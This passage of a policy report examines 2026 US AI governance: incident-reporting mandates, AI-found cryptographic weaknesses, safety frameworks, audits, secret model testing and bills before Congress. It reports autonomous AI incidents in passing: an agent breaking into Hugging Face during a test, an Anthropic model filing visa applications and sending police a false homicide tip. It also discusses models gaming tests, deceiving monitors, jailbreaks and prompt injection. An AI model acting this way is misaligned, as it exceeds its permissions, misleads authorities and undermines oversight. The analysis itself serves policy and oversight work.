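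Evidence is also harder to obtain for incidents in which an agent acts on its own. Outsiders often find ordinary software flaws and can publish them if the developer does nothing, but the developer holds the logs that explain an agent's actions. Those logs may also be evidence against the developer, as in California's suit against OpenAI over the break-in. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's findings. METR especially wants to know what the agents were trying to achieve and how their training led them to it.

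Proposals for a federal reporting system predate the break-in. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress for a voluntary national hub for reporting AI failures, accidents and security breaches. A later proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would require reports of the most serious events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary system is likely to miss the cases that most embarrass companies, so mandatory reporting makes sense at least for the most serious events.

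### The White House statement of October 9

On October 9, 2026, the White House announced what news reports called a reporting mandate. The official text is a short statement from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump had set up to decide how the government should handle AI. They gave it to Axios, which printed it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

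Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any of the department's systems. Philadelphia police separately reported that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September.

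The task force's leaders wrote that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation," and warned that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs. Curi and colleagues read the requirements as applying to every AI company.

The wording is strong, but the statement lacks most of what would make it a legal duty:

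| Question | What the statement provides |
|---|---|
| Which law requires the reports? | None named; it refers only to a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies |
| What counts as an incident? | No definition |
| How soon must a company report? | "Immediately" |
| Which office receives the report? | Not specified |
| What is the penalty? | None stated |

The memorandum appears to be the nonbinding White House accord, which cannot legally oblige the six companies that signed it, or anyone else, to do anything. By comparison, Congress passed a law in 2022 to require reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure within 72 hours. That law gave CISA the power to write detailed rules and issue subpoenas, and it limited the use of the reports in lawsuits.

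Later events support the narrower reading. The task force formally adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for its work that runs until mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Participants did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, the defense official who had negotiated with Anthropic, was assigned to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Officials had therefore declared reporting compulsory before they had a system to receive the reports.

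Companies still have practical reasons to comply. The government buys their products, and it showed in June that it could take a model off the market with a single letter. But regulators could use a company's prompt report against it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, helps lead the task force, and the FTC is investigating safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. Without a promise to limit how regulators use the reports, companies may report the minimum and have lawyers review each report first, which would slow the warnings that officials want.

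### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models, while being tested by researchers, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic 2026), the companies said they had promptly informed the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

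Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. In late November, the company published theoretical findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some new standards meant to withstand quantum computers, after showing them to outside cryptographers and the government. Anthropic thus seems to publish attacks that have no practical effect yet and hold back those that concern systems people rely on.

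The usual 90-day deadline makes little sense for the December findings, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and no patch can remove them. Organizations have to replace the algorithms, which takes years. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a separate order that Trump signed in June gave agencies until 2035 to finish moving to the new "post-quantum" standards, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

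The public learned of the discoveries in pieces. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," but said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. It did not say whether anyone had broken these methods.

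*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears online that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, according to *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (Bloomingbit, December 2026). Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

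Some people also confused the secret findings with Anthropic's published work on lattices, which was dangerous because anyone who thought the new standards were broken might delay adopting them. NIST (2026) had to state on December 3 that it remained confident in those standards. Two days later, the companies explained that the secret weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. They could have said so on December 2 without helping attackers.

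### How much to disclose, and when

The main argument for withholding details is that attackers can use them at once, while defenders need time. How much time secrecy buys depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of finding a weakness in any given month. The chance that it does so within a year is:

> 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

If the chance of someone else finding a weakness is 20% a month, the chance over a year is 93%. Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately and in recent months, which suggests that capable models make rediscovery fairly likely. The two companies build similar models, though, so laboratories with weaker ones may need much longer.

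Early warning is especially useful in cryptography because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The longer an organization keeps using a weak algorithm, the more of its data adversaries may eventually read, so telling people to switch helps even if nobody tells them why.

Details are worth releasing early when they let defenders do something that a bare warning would not. Hospital technicians need to know which version of a program is vulnerable, and AI developers need the text of a jailbreak to test their own safeguards. Most organizations do not need the details of an attack on an encryption algorithm, because the remedy is to adopt a standard that is already available. They would benefit from knowing which algorithm to replace first, but naming it would also help rival laboratories target it with their models.

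Secrecy makes it harder to check what companies and officials say. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, provided some outside confirmation by calling the discovery new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). But independent cryptographers still cannot judge how serious it is.

Telling the government first also means telling the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. An intelligence agency can use a weakness until its targets replace the algorithm. The NSA's public call for a faster switch suggests that it put defense first here, but it could still use the weaknesses in the meantime. The federal government has an interagency process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it knows about or keep them for intelligence work. Officials have not said whether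 they applied it to these findings.

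## Published safety frameworks, outside audits and government secrecy

Publishing the details of an attack can help attackers. It is usually safer to publish how a company tests its models or how the government chooses which models to review, which lets outsiders check whether anyone is managing the risk well. The benefits and dangers of openness also depend on who discloses the information and who receives it.

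| Who informs whom | How this can reduce risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers inform the public | Researchers can check claims, customers can compare products, and everyone can see whether a company keeps its promises | Companies choose what to reveal, and attackers can read it too |
| Developers inform the government | Officials can check claims and promises against secrets that would be dangerous to publish | The public has to trust the officials |
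| The government informs the public about its own rules | Companies know what to expect, and courts and Congress can check for unfair treatment | Developers may learn how to get around the rules |

Attack success rates from different vendors are hard to compare. Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency is choosing between two assistants whose vendors have published rates of 0.5% and 3%. If the first vendor tested only old attacks, its assistant could easily be the less secure one. CAISI's AgentDojo tests showed how much the choice of attacks matters. A published rate is therefore useful to buyers only if the vendor also explains how it ran the test.

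### What a developer's safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out in advance what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write their own. The frameworks differ in detail, but most have four main parts:

- Capability thresholds describe the abilities that call for more protection. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI set one threshold at meaningful help for novices in making known biological or chemical weapons.
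- Tests show whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close.
- Safeguards have to be in place before the company releases a model that has reached the threshold.
- Security measures protect the weights from theft.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its tests could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic therefore applied the stricter safeguards and security without first establishing that the model needed them. This was sensible, because short tests cannot reliably show that a model lacks an ability. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard to exclude some insider threats.

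Most frameworks are still vague about the hardest decisions. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) compared those of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored them between 8% and 35% on 65 criteria. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would pause development. Without a stated stopping point, outsiders have little to hold a company to. The criteria are demanding, however, and a low score does not prove that a company's models are unsafe.

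### How California and New York made publication a duty

No federal law requires a developer to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2025, was the first state law to require one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Both laws apply unless Congress overrides them.

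| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same companies |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
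| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

An operation is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for training a language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The largest model in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and about 260 billion tokens of training text:

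> 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²²

The legal threshold is nearly 5,000 times higher, so it excludes almost all academic work. It is also easy to apply, because a developer knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that developers can keep a model under such a threshold, that better algorithms need less computation, and that inexpensive further training can change what a model can do.

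Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes its assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it took out. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because outsiders can rarely see whether a company follows its own procedures.

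SB 53 also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those models never reach a customer, so a requirement to publish at release would not cover them.

California's legislators largely let companies decide what to promise. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds, but it can set them high. The Attorney General can penalize a company for breaking its own framework, which gives lawyers a reason to write a vague one. The penalty is also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation, and delaying a launch could cost it weeks of revenue. Bad publicity and the effect on later lawsuits probably deter companies more than the fine does.

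SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most vulnerabilities fall outside that definition, so a developer could comply fully and still sell an assistant with a flaw like EchoLeak.

### How well companies have kept their promises

The largest study of compliance covers an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 on matters such as testing, security and reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

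The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. But nobody outside those 11 companies could confirm that they had kept the promise. An auditor who can inspect security in confidence would be more useful here than further publication.

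Companies have also published safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Anyone deciding whether to use the model in those weeks could not consult the document. In February 2025 xAI promised a final safety framework within three months, but it did not publish one until August.

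A company can also change a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that pausing alone while competitors continued would not make the world safer. That may be true, but Anthropic knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Because it had published both versions, critics could at least see what it had removed.

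The first prominent dispute under SB 53 came the same month. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Before SB 53, the dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation. Now the Attorney General can take it up, although the ambiguous wording makes a violation harder to prove.

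These cases come from critics looking for failures, so they don't show how often companies break their promises. Together with the 2023 commitments, they suggest that companies publish documents more readily than they let anyone verify the contents.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 is meant to add that verification. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so later announcements list SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

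The document is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems on their own.
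2. Have an internal team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee all of this and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

Banks use a similar arrangement. The people who run a control are poorly placed to judge it, so another team checks their work, and an outsider checks both. The board committee matters because the managers responsible for a launch may not act on bad news if the auditor reports only to them.

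The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing." Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion."

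In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitments as a path toward self-regulation, though with questions still open. The commitments go further than California's SB 53 in that signers promised to have an outside assessor, while SB 53 only requires a company to describe how it uses them. Unlike the commitments, however, SB 53 carries penalties and a duty to publish.

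### The December deadlines

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can delay a launch |
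| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see, and when the audit has to be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How far into the future the timeline can run |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee does not meet |

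The order of the dates is awkward because companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that auditors would normally check them against. Board committees are supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, and most will probably meet without a finished audit. The early dates may still be useful, because an auditor who arrives before the standards are final can point out any that would be impossible to check.

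The wording of the third commitment has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether a company's controls work. In December, the White House said the auditor would "monitor model safety," according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An auditor could assess controls by confirming that a company tests every model before release and keeps the results, but monitoring safety would require testing the models or watching what they do, which takes more access and different skills.

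In the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had looked into an early alert from a monitoring tool and let the test continue. An auditor who checked only that the tool existed and that staff responded to alerts could have approved the arrangement. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to question the decision to continue the test.

*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord still has no penalties, so nothing happens automatically if a company misses a date. The administration could criticize the company or favor its competitors for federal contracts. The FTC might bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it would not bring one against a company that only admitted it was late. The public may not find out about a missed date, because the roadmap is the only item on the list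 that the companies agreed to announce.

### Who counts as an independent auditor?

The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and the accord does not define independence. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and a company that wants an easy audit can look for the cheapest firm. American accounting had this problem before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by banning the auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect those auditors, and AI auditing has no equivalent.

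Two critics from the auditing business make this point. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Such rules would help both writers' industry. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so strict accreditation would keep out some of her competitors. The argument is still sound, because the same incentives caused trouble in accounting.

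Accreditation alone would not be enough, since a firm that is good at checking passwords and access logs may know little about testing a model for dangerous abilities. It would help if each company published at least its auditor's name, what else the auditor sells to the company, which models and records the auditor could examine, and a summary of the findings. Publishing this would help attackers little if the summary left out unfixed weaknesses.

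### The secret framework for testing models

The White House has asked companies to let outsiders check their work, but Axios reported that it does not plan to publish its own August framework for reviewing frontier models. The researchers, smaller developers and customers affected by the framework have therefore had to rely on leaks for information about it.

There are serious security reasons to keep parts of the testing secret. If a developer knows the test questions, it can train a model to do badly on them or to refuse only those tasks. The questions could also reveal what the NSA knows. If a test involves breaking into a certain kind of industrial controller, foreign intelligence services that saw it would learn that the controller can be broken into, and perhaps how. Criminals would learn whose accounts are most worth stealing even from a list of the models that crossed the threshold.

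Published thresholds encourage companies to stay just below them. In October 2022, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China based on their computing power and how fast they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip with slower connections, which put it under the limit. The department tightened the rule a year later.

That example is weaker evidence against openness than it seems, because Nvidia's chip really was slower at exchanging data. If a developer avoided federal review by making a model that was really worse at hacking, the threshold would have reduced the danger. Gaming is harmful when a model does badly in the test and well afterward. Keeping the test tasks secret does much more to prevent that than keeping the general threshold secret.

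Critics of secrecy argue that it could hide officials' mistakes and abuses. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could deliberately abuse the process, either by holding back one company's model and approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or by secretly demanding changes to a model's political content as a condition of release. Both examples are hypothetical, but a company that depends on the next approval would be reluctant to complain if either happened.

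Honest officials can also apply a standard inconsistently when nobody sees it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the approvals in June as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system," in remarks that PYMNTS reprinted. He was talking about the weeks before the framework existed. The written framework may have improved the process, but the public can't tell whether it did.

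Secrecy would also make any appeal difficult, because officials do not have to give a developer reasons for their decision. Customers, such as a hospital that builds its software on a model, also cannot judge how likely the government is to delay the next version.

### Which parts could be published safely?

De Mooy accepts that some technical details of the AI review should stay secret. Export controls offer a useful precedent. She points out that for decades the government has published thresholds for encryption and computer hardware while classifying the methods it uses to assess them. The table applies this division between public thresholds and classified methods to the August framework, using rough judgments.

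| Part of the framework | What publishing it could give away | Could the government publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of ability that trigger a review | Little, since Anthropic and others already describe them | Yes |
| Exact scores that trigger a review | How close a developer can go | Perhaps, if the tasks stay secret |
| Test tasks and answers | How to cheat, and what the NSA knows | No |
| Time limits and possible outcomes | Almost nothing | Yes |
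| Rules for choosing trusted partners | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Names of trusted partners | Targets for anyone who wants to steal access | Usually, with exceptions for sensitive sites |
| Flaws found in a particular model | A way to attack it | Only after a fix |

Publishing the rules for choosing partners is probably the easiest disclosure to defend. De Mooy estimated in August that about 100 organizations had early access, with no published criteria. A power company that wants to find flaws in its own software before criminals do cannot tell whether it qualifies or how to apply. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. Anthropic named eleven of its partners when it announced Mythos Preview, so naming partners is not always too dangerous.

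Time limits are more contentious. De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, with written reasons, and wants developers to be free to release the model if time runs out. Officials who found a serious danger on the last day would then need a specific legal power to hold the model back. The June order already states that it creates no power to block a release, so the proposal would mainly force officials to be open about the power they were using, though some would call it too risky.

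She also asks for yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and what the government decided. Few companies make such models, so readers could often work out which model a figure referred to, but this is a weak reason for secrecy because a delayed launch is hard to hide. OpenAI, for example, announced that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

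Someone outside the agency could still check the parts that have to stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists suggests federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and staff who can examine classified tests. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, so they would have little reason to judge one leniently. But many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they may be less willing to tell the agency that its threshold is wrong. Inspectors general or congressional committees with their own technical staff could check for favoritism more independently, although they would need help to judge whether the tests measure hacking ability well.

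## Bills before Congress

Most of what the federal government asked of AI developers in 2026 rested on voluntary agreements, contracts, or laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. A new statute could bind every developer, but Congress had not passed one by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

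### The main proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on June 4. Its core provisions would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The draft also extends well beyond security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* mentions, for example, a duty to disclose mass layoffs related to AI.

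Obernolte and Trahan introduced that core as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three current bills.

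Two other drafts became public in the fall. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes one by Senate negotiators. Anthropic circulated the other privately until Politico obtained it in October.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private auditors | An attorney general asks a court | Overrides laws on developing models for three years |
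| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Department suspends the model | Overrides some laws on frontier models |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Unclear | The government blocks an unsafe model | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Registered private evaluators | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Overrides some laws |
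| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Private verifiers | The Commerce Department blocks a dangerous model | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | The Commerce Secretary blocks the model | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (introduced December 3) | Private verifiers | A model needs approval before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |

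Other bills are narrower. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test the most powerful models before release, including for vulnerability to jailbreaks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

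### Which developers the FRONTIER Act would cover

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's law. A developer's obligations depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. For companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed verification organization also assesses how well they manage catastrophic risks.

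Because the July bill counts spending, it would cover a startup that spent $3 billion on training over three years while earning $40 million a year. The June draft would not have, since it covered only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The Commerce Department can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a model with dangerous abilities may eventually need only 10²⁵ operations to train, and Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

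### Safety standards and testing

The FRONTIER and SAFE bills differ most on what counts as safe enough. Verifiers under the July FRONTIER bill would check whether a company reduces risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Read as simple arithmetic, the test is:

> expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm it would cause

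Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The model would pass unless the yearly probability of the catastrophe were above 10%, though few people would accept a 9% chance. The definition allows a regulator to give extra weight to extreme losses but does not require it. It also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure well.

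According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, whereas SAFE would require models to meet standards set by the government. SAFE would also require testing before a company uses a model internally. A check before public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

SAFE goes further than the other bills on the pace of development. It would allow CAISI to require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

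Placing government evaluators inside companies would reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own auditor, but CAISI would need far more than its current $10 million budget. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends licensing private verifiers, arguing that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competition among verifiers might produce better tests, though it could also produce lenient ones. To prevent leniency, the July FRONTIER bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and would let the department revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

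Anthropic's draft bill is looser. It would only require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, and it would let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would still have a reason to please the companies that hire them.

### Penalties, liability and starting dates

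The June draft set a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day in the July FRONTIER bill. A 90-day violation could therefore cost a company up to $90 million instead of $1 million.

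These penalties go to the government and do not compensate victims. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability fits the Hugging Face break-in well, but it fits agent hijacking less clearly, because the attacker intended the action even if the developer and the user did not. It does not seem to cover cases where a criminal deliberately uses a model to break into a hospital.

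Companies would have a year from enactment to publish their frameworks under the July FRONTIER bill. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the bill's biggest problem. If AI cyber capabilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February, they would grow about fourteenfold in that time:

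> 2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14

### How three bills would handle a serious jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak a week after a company releases a frontier model. The jailbreak works on most hacking requests, and independent testers confirm that it gives novices expert-level exploits they could not get elsewhere. Nobody has used it in an attack yet.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer might not have to report a jailbreak of its model to the government. The bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which it defines as unauthorized access to a model's weights, actual harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, or deception by the model that undermines its developer's monitoring and raises catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that has harmed no one does not clearly fit this definition. If someone then used the jailbreak to cause more than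 $1 billion in damage, the developer would have 72 hours to report the incident, compared with 15 days in the June draft, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

Before any such harm occurred, the company would have to follow its own framework. The government could penalize it for breaking a specific promise, such as blocking serious jailbreaks within three days, but a violation of a promise only to "respond appropriately" would be hard to prove. The Commerce Department could also take the blunter step of suspending a model's deployment, according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation.

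The July bill also treats uplift differently from Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks, which ignores help that other models already provide. The bill excludes information that the public can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model," so the same answer from a rival's chatbot would not be enough to trigger the exclusion. The baseline for measuring uplift would therefore not rise with every new model release. A company could still argue that help from a rival's free chatbot is "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

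Under SAFE, government evaluators already working at the company could reproduce the jailbreak and try the same requests on other models. In June, Anthropic made that comparison. If the evaluators confirmed the danger, the Commerce Secretary could halt the model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes this power as one for "a serious and immediate danger." Officials might also be able to demand a repair without a shutdown once the safety standards took effect, but for the first 18 months they would have few options between halting the model and relying on the company's cooperation.

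Anthropic's draft would probably be the slowest. Registered evaluators would assess a company and its models periodically, so the next assessment of this model might be months away. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after the assessment ended to tell the Commerce Department. The government would then have to show a court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The jailbreak in this example might meet that standard, but Amazon's finding about Fable 5 almost certainly would not have.

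Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He has a point, because courts often read a specific new law as limiting older, more general powers, such as the export controls used in June. But a requirement to convince a judge would guard against another shutdown based on as little public evidence as June's. A short emergency order followed by quick court review would be a reasonable compromise.

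### Misuse, vulnerabilities and deployed models

Several of the proposals focus on misuse that could cause a catastrophe and would do less about weaknesses that let attackers turn an ordinary AI product against its owner. The table gives a rough interpretation of each proposal.

| Proposal | Misuse | Vulnerabilities | Security of models in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Published plans for catastrophic risks | Mainly those that could lead to a catastrophe | Mostly the company's own plan, with outside audits |
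| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks must address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons | Frameworks must protect unpublished weights from theft and tampering | The company's own framework |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests before deployment | Depends on the standards the government writes | Binding federal standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Depends on what approval requires | Depends on the conditions of approval |
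| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care | Duty of care | Probably reasonable precautions instead of a fixed standard |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Mainly those that could lead to a catastrophe | Periodic outside evaluation |

Like California's SB 53, the July FRONTIER bill would do little about flaws such as EchoLeak, which is far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. The Senate draft might do more, because a duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and prompt injection is now foreseeable. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable, which could take years. SAFE could provide clearer rules sooner if its standards included resistance to hijacking.

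### The fight over state law

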